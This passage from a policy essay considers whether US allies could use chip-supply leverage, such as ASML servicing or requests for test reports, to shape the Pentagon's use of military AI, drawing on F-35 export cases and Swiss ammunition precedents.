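The American military needs much less AI hardware than cloud companies do. A targeting model runs on a few servers, and the Pentagon's suppliers already own most of the world's AI chips. The Defense Production Act also lets the government put military orders ahead of civilian ones. If the military took 1% of the high-bandwidth memory made worldwide (an invented figure) and South Korea stopped all sales to the United States, the American company Micron, with its 18% share, could still fill the military's orders many times over, and the shortage would fall on cloud companies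 and their customers.

A long interruption in chip supplies would eventually affect the military, because developers need new chips to train their next models. But it would also damage the whole American economy, and a friendly government seems unlikely to do that just to pressure the Pentagon into changing one targeting rule.

American chip factories weaken Taiwan's position more than the Netherlands'. TSMC has made advanced chips in Arizona since late 2024 and announced in 2025 that it would invest $165 billion there. These factories reduce American dependence on Taiwan, but they still need machines from the Dutch company ASML. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the more pressure Washington is under to reproduce its work at home. An ally that talks openly about using its chokepoint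 adds to that pressure. Bego expects more countries to develop their own chokepoints, which would help the allies but take years.

### Acting together, and for what

The Netherlands could withhold EUV machines without anyone's help, and South Korea could do the same with most high-bandwidth memory. They would need partners mainly to withstand the American reaction. A Chatham House chapter on sovereign AI argues that collective action makes it harder to isolate or coerce any one member, and that it works best when the members face common threats, trust each other and can enforce discipline.

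The allies face common threats, including Russia, China and North Korea, but they rely on the United States to deter those threats. They also struggle to agree with one another. For example, Brookings notes that the EU joined Pax Silica after initial opposition from France.

Washington may also discourage allied suppliers from organising separately. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the signatories of June's joint statement on AI. According to Brookings, the draft describes signing the Pax Silica Declaration as incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target is a Chinese-led AI organisation that Kazakhstan had joined while also signing the Declaration. But the draft does not name China, and its wording could cover an allied scheme for testing military AI. Reuters could not establish whether the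 department would send the letter.

A more basic difficulty is that allies care more about their own access to frontier AI than about how the United States military uses it. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* urges middle powers to use their positions in the supply chain aggressively and to negotiate jointly, but the aim is reliable access. Leicht worries that AI providers will raise prices, divert scarce computing to customers they value more, or cut a country off. Chatham House likewise recommends trading specialised products for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing. Chicago Policy Review expects close allies to bargain for better models, shorter delays and protection against sudden withdrawal, which June's shutdown of two Anthropic models made more urgent.

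A government that uses its leverage to change an American targeting rule has less left to secure its own access to American AI. It has reason to put access first, because its companies would quickly notice losing a frontier model, while few voters will read a Pentagon directive. This tradeoff would discourage even allies that trusted each other completely from pressing for such changes. The two goals stop conflicting only where access and assurance overlap, as when an ally needs test results to use an American model safely.

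### From the factory to the strike

Dutch law covers ASML's sale to a chipmaker but not the later sales through which chips reach an army. The Dutch government could instead tell Washington directly that ASML will stop work unless American forces follow a certain rule. This would avoid that legal limit, but it would replace a licence condition with an ultimatum between governments. It would also give the Dutch government no way to check whether officers obey the rule.

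Ariga's assurance requirements are better placed to shape American use, because a contract for a shared system is much closer to its users. But the requirements cover only what allies buy or share. American forces could meet every requirement on an allied network and still use a different model, under different rules, when operating alone.

### What Washington could do in return

The United States has legal power over many of the same allied firms through its foreign direct product rules. ASML's EUV machines also need light sources that the company makes in San Diego, so an American ban on exporting them could stop it from building new machines. Such a ban would hurt American chipmakers as badly as anyone, so Washington would be unlikely to impose one over a minor dispute.

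The United States has options that would do it less harm. Brookings expects that even a cautious effort by middle powers to build AI capacity together could lead Washington to put conditions on licences for advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or use security ties to discourage members. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Delaying the licences for those chips by a few months would hurt Japan and have little effect on the United States.

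Tariffs are another option. Section 232 of a 1962 trade law lets the president tax imports on national-security grounds, and Brookings notes that the current framework covers chips and chipmaking equipment. A tariff on lithography machines would make the new American factories more expensive, so Washington might prefer to tax something else. European governments already worry about American tariffs. The Dutch government's *Verslag Raad Buitenlandse Zaken Handel van 22 mei 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of EU trade ministers, welcomed progress on implementing the EU's trade deal with the United States and asked the European Commission to make sure that Washington kept its side, including on steel and aluminium products.

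The United States and its allies depend on each other, so supporters of allied leverage can argue that Washington would hurt itself by retaliating. Brookings instead sees mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on all sides. It argues that the allies should not use their inputs to apply pressure, because this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. The two sides' options are also unequal, because Washington can choose from many small penalties and stop whenever it likes, while the Dutch government would be threatening to damage the world's chip supply.

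### British parts for Israeli jets

Arms exports provide some evidence of what allies do when a condition on military conduct conflicts with an American-led programme. On 2 September 2024 Britain suspended about 30 export licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza. It exempted parts for the F-35, an American-designed fighter jet, unless officials could identify them as bound for Israel.

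The Palestinian human rights group Al-Haq challenged the exemption in the High Court. The judgment in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (Males and Steyn, 2025) sets out the government's reasoning in unusual detail. Britain's published criteria require ministers to refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the goods will be used in a serious violation of international humanitarian law. The foreign secretary found such a risk and called this "the only conclusion available to him".

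Britain also controlled a chokepoint. It is the second-largest supplier of F-35 parts after the United States and the only supplier of many that the aircraft needs to fly, including ejection seats. But most spare parts go into a global pool that supplies every F-35 customer, so officials could not usually tell which ones would reach Israel. The defence secretary advised that Britain could not stop supplying Israel without disrupting the whole programme. He warned that a general suspension would weaken NATO's defences and undermine American confidence in Britain.

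Officials considered asking the other partner countries to stop supplying Israel, but rejected the idea as having "no realistic prospect of success". The judges, who had seen secret evidence, thought this rational. They described a "blunt choice" between accepting the exemption and leaving the programme, as quoted in GDN Online's *Court rejects NGO’s challenge over F-35 parts to Israel*. The Court of Appeal (2025) refused Al-Haq permission to appeal that November.

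Britain never threatened to withhold the parts, so the case does not show how Washington would have responded to a threat. But it shows how unwilling an ally can be to make one, since ministers had an irreplaceable product, a published rule and a clear finding of risk, and still put the programme first. Britain flies the F-35 itself, so stopping the parts would have grounded its own jets as well. A demand about American conduct would have been even harder to make, because Britain was also trying to protect American confidence.

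### A Dutch warehouse and a condition on Gaza

In the Netherlands, by contrast, the appeal court in The Hague ordered the government on 12 February 2024 to stop deliveries of F-35 parts to Israel within seven days. Oxfam Novib and other groups had brought the case. The parts are American-owned and stored for several air forces, including Israel's, at a warehouse in Woensdrecht, in the south-west of the country. In the Dutch government's *State lodges appeal in cassation against judgment on distribution of F-35 parts* (2024), ministers promised to obey but announced an appeal, arguing that foreign policy was for the government to decide.

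The ruling allowed the government to set a condition on military operations. The Dutch government's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2024), a letter to parliament that April, explains that the government could license parts for Israel again if a wider regional war broke out, provided Israel did not use its F-35s in Gaza. Ministers thought Iran's missile and drone attack on Israel that month met the first requirement, and opened talks with Israel about the second.

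The talks are not known to have produced an agreement. A promise would have been hard to check anyway, because the same jet, with its Dutch-supplied part, can be used both to defend Israel against Iran and to bomb Gaza.

In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the appeal court should have left the minister to assess the risk of exporting F-35 parts to Israel, and gave the minister six weeks to do so (*Minister must perform reassessment of licence to export F-35 parts to Israel*, 2025). A minister who chooses to review a licence must apply the legal test of clear risk and, as the Dutch government told parliament, may not weigh wider foreign-policy interests. British ministers had weighed those interests. The Dutch minister kept the ban on deliveries to Israel in November 2025 because a month was too short to judge whether the new ceasefire in Gaza would last, according to the Dutch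 government's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025). The government kept the ban again in May 2026.

The law therefore made the Dutch refusal more believable than a minister's threat would have been. An ally can offer a minister a trade deal in return for new licences, but the minister has no power to accept if the risk is clear.

But the ban was narrow. Dutch-made parts for new aircraft still went to the United States, and Dutch officials assess those shipments as exports to the United States because nobody yet knows which country will get each jet. Government lawyers had argued that a ban would mean little because the United States would deliver the parts to Israel anyway, according to the trade publication WorldECR (2025).

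Ministers refused to go further. In the April 2024 letter, the Dutch government wrote that some Dutch companies are the only suppliers of certain parts. A complete halt would stop production of every F-35 until someone found alternatives, and would leave the roughly 1,000 jets already in service without new parts. The government gave this as a reason to keep supplying, but the same dependence gave the Netherlands leverage that it decided not to use.

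### Swiss ammunition in German stores

In 2022 Germany asked Switzerland for permission to send Ukraine about 12,400 rounds of Swiss-supplied ammunition for the Gepard, an anti-aircraft gun that is good at shooting down drones. Germany had promised in writing not to pass the ammunition on without Swiss consent. Switzerland refused, because its law bars arms exports to a country in an international armed conflict and because, as a neutral state, it must treat both sides equally.

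Germany kept its promise and did not ship the Swiss rounds, although Switzerland could not have stopped the trucks and many Germans thought the Swiss refusal indefensible. This is good evidence that a friendly government may honour a written condition it dislikes, even in an emergency.

Germany also found another supplier. In February 2023 it ordered 300,000 rounds, about 24 times the number it had asked to transfer, from the German arms company Rheinmetall, which set up a production line in Germany. The first deliveries reached Ukraine that September, about 17 months after the first Swiss refusal. Switzerland could block the transfer of its own rounds but could only delay the supply of this ammunition to Ukraine. An EUV machine is far harder to copy than ammunition, so a customer would need longer to replace the Netherlands as a supplier than Germany needed to replace Switzerland.

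### A condition on lithography servicing

Suppose the Dutch government lets ASML service EUV machines for American chip production only as long as a person approves every AI-assisted strike by American forces. Restricting servicing would probably give the Dutch more leverage than restricting new sales, because factories depend on ASML's engineers, software and spare parts to keep their machines running.

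The minister would probably need new legislation. The EU's dual-use regulation controls technical help only for the narrow purposes that also trigger controls on unlisted goods, and it exempts help given in the United States. An EU-wide general licence covers most listed goods sent there, so spare parts would usually need no individual licence to which the minister could add a condition. The F-35 rulings would not help much either, because they concern military goods and a court would struggle to find a clear risk that repairing a machine in Arizona would lead to an unlawful strike.

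The new law would also have to define an AI-assisted strike. A definition that included automatic missile defences would apply to Goalkeeper, a Dutch-made gun that has protected Dutch warships from missiles for decades. But if the definition covered only the choice of targets, American forces could let software choose the weapon, the route and the moment of attack.

The Dutch government would have difficulty detecting a breach. The Pentagon has already stated that humans made the final decisions in the war with Iran, so it could claim to comply from the first day. Dutch officials would have no right to see the American logs. Dutch officers at a joint headquarters might notice a colleague approving targets every few seconds, but they would probably not be invited back if they reported it to ASML's regulator. Journalists might reveal a breach months later, and the two governments would then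 argue about whether a quick click counts as approval.

**Enforcement.** If the Dutch government established a breach, it could order ASML to stop sending engineers and parts, but Washington might order ASML's thousands of employees in the United States to keep working. If 4% of the EUV machines still running failed each month (again an invented figure), about 22% would be idle after six months and about 39% after a year. The military could still have its chips made first on the machines that worked.

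The Dutch government would also have to choose which factories to cut off. If it cut off only those in the United States, American companies could order more chips from Taiwan. If it also cut off TSMC's factories in Taiwan, it would cause a worldwide chip shortage that would affect Dutch hospitals and carmakers across Europe. TSMC would also suffer for Pentagon decisions it does not influence.

The American loss from a long interruption, *L*, would be enormous. But American officials would doubt that the Netherlands would carry out the threat, so *p* might be 0.1. They might put *q*, the chance that the Dutch would keep their side of the bargain, at 0.9. The largest concession Washington would make is then worth (0.1 + 0.9 − 1) × *L*, which is zero however large *L* is. The Netherlands could not obtain even a trivial concession by this threat, although it controls the clearest chokepoint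 in the chip industry.

If *p* rose to 0.3, Washington would be willing to make concessions worth up to a fifth of an enormous loss, far more than it would give up by accepting a rule on human approval. A binding law like the one behind the F-35 ban could raise *p*, as could a public commitment from several allies. But Washington would have months to respond while the Dutch parliament debated the law, and could threaten tariffs, delay chip licences or question its commitment to defend Europe. The Dutch government would most likely withdraw the bill in return for a true statement that American policy already requires appropriate human judgment, and American use of military AI would not change.

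### A request for test reports

Suppose the Netherlands asks for much less. Dutch and American officers use the same model on a shared network to rank possible targets. Without involving ASML, the Dutch defence ministry announces that its forces will use a new version only after receiving a test report. The report must give the version, the number and type of test cases, the error rate for each kind of target and any known failures.

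The ministry already has the legal power it needs, because it decides what its own forces use. The Netherlands is also party to the 1977 protocol that requires legal reviews of new weapons, so the ministry can present the request as part of its own legal duties rather than as a judgement on American conduct.

Checking is also easier, because the ministry can see whether the report has arrived and Dutch engineers can repeat some of the tests. If the report gives three mistakes in 3,000 cases, a sample of 300 should contain 0.3 mistakes on average. If the report is accurate, the engineers would find two or more mistakes in the sample only about 4% of the time, so finding that many would give them good reason to ask questions. If no report came, the ministry would keep its officers on the older version.

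The Pentagon would probably object mainly on grounds of secrecy, because an enemy could use a list of a model's errors to learn how to hide. It could address this by sharing the report only with cleared allied testers. The request need not slow the Pentagon down, because American units could deploy the new version on schedule while the Dutch waited.

Suppose preparing the reports costs the Pentagon $2 million a year, and losing Dutch data and cooperation on the system would cost it $20 million. If *p* is 0.7 and *q* is 0.95, the Pentagon would pay up to 0.65 × $20 million, or $13 million, so it sends the reports. The potential loss is tiny compared with the loss from a chip shortage, but the threat is believable and the reports cost little.

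| | Human approval of strikes | Test reports for shared systems |
|---|---|---|
| What the Netherlands withholds | Servicing of EUV machines | Its own use of a new model version |
| Legal basis | Probably a new law | Existing power over Dutch forces |
| How it detects a breach | Leaks, or American logs it cannot see | No report arrives, or repeated tests disagree with it |
| Who suffers if it acts | Chip buyers worldwide | Both forces on one shared system |
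| Likely American response | Pressure on the Dutch government | A report, perhaps classified and incomplete |
| Possible effect on American conduct | Large, if Washington complied | Small and indirect |

The milder demand could still fail. Dutch officers would have to work with an older model while their American colleagues used a better one, and in a war their commanders would press the ministry to waive the requirement for a report. Britain's decision on F-35 parts suggests ministers would often give way. The report would not have to show good results either, so the Pentagon could disclose a poor error rate and use the model anyway, though Dutch officers would at least know when to distrust it.

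Allies might gain more lasting influence through an exchange than through a threat. Under a framework proposed in Chicago Policy Review, the United States would give allies clearer guarantees of access to its models, and allies with access to the best ones would commit to cybersecurity standards, incident reports and controls on users. Test reports would fit easily into this exchange, because an ally can hardly report an incident properly without knowing how the model should behave. If several allies asked for the same report, a developer would probably write it once and give it to every customer, including American units whose commanders had not asked for it.
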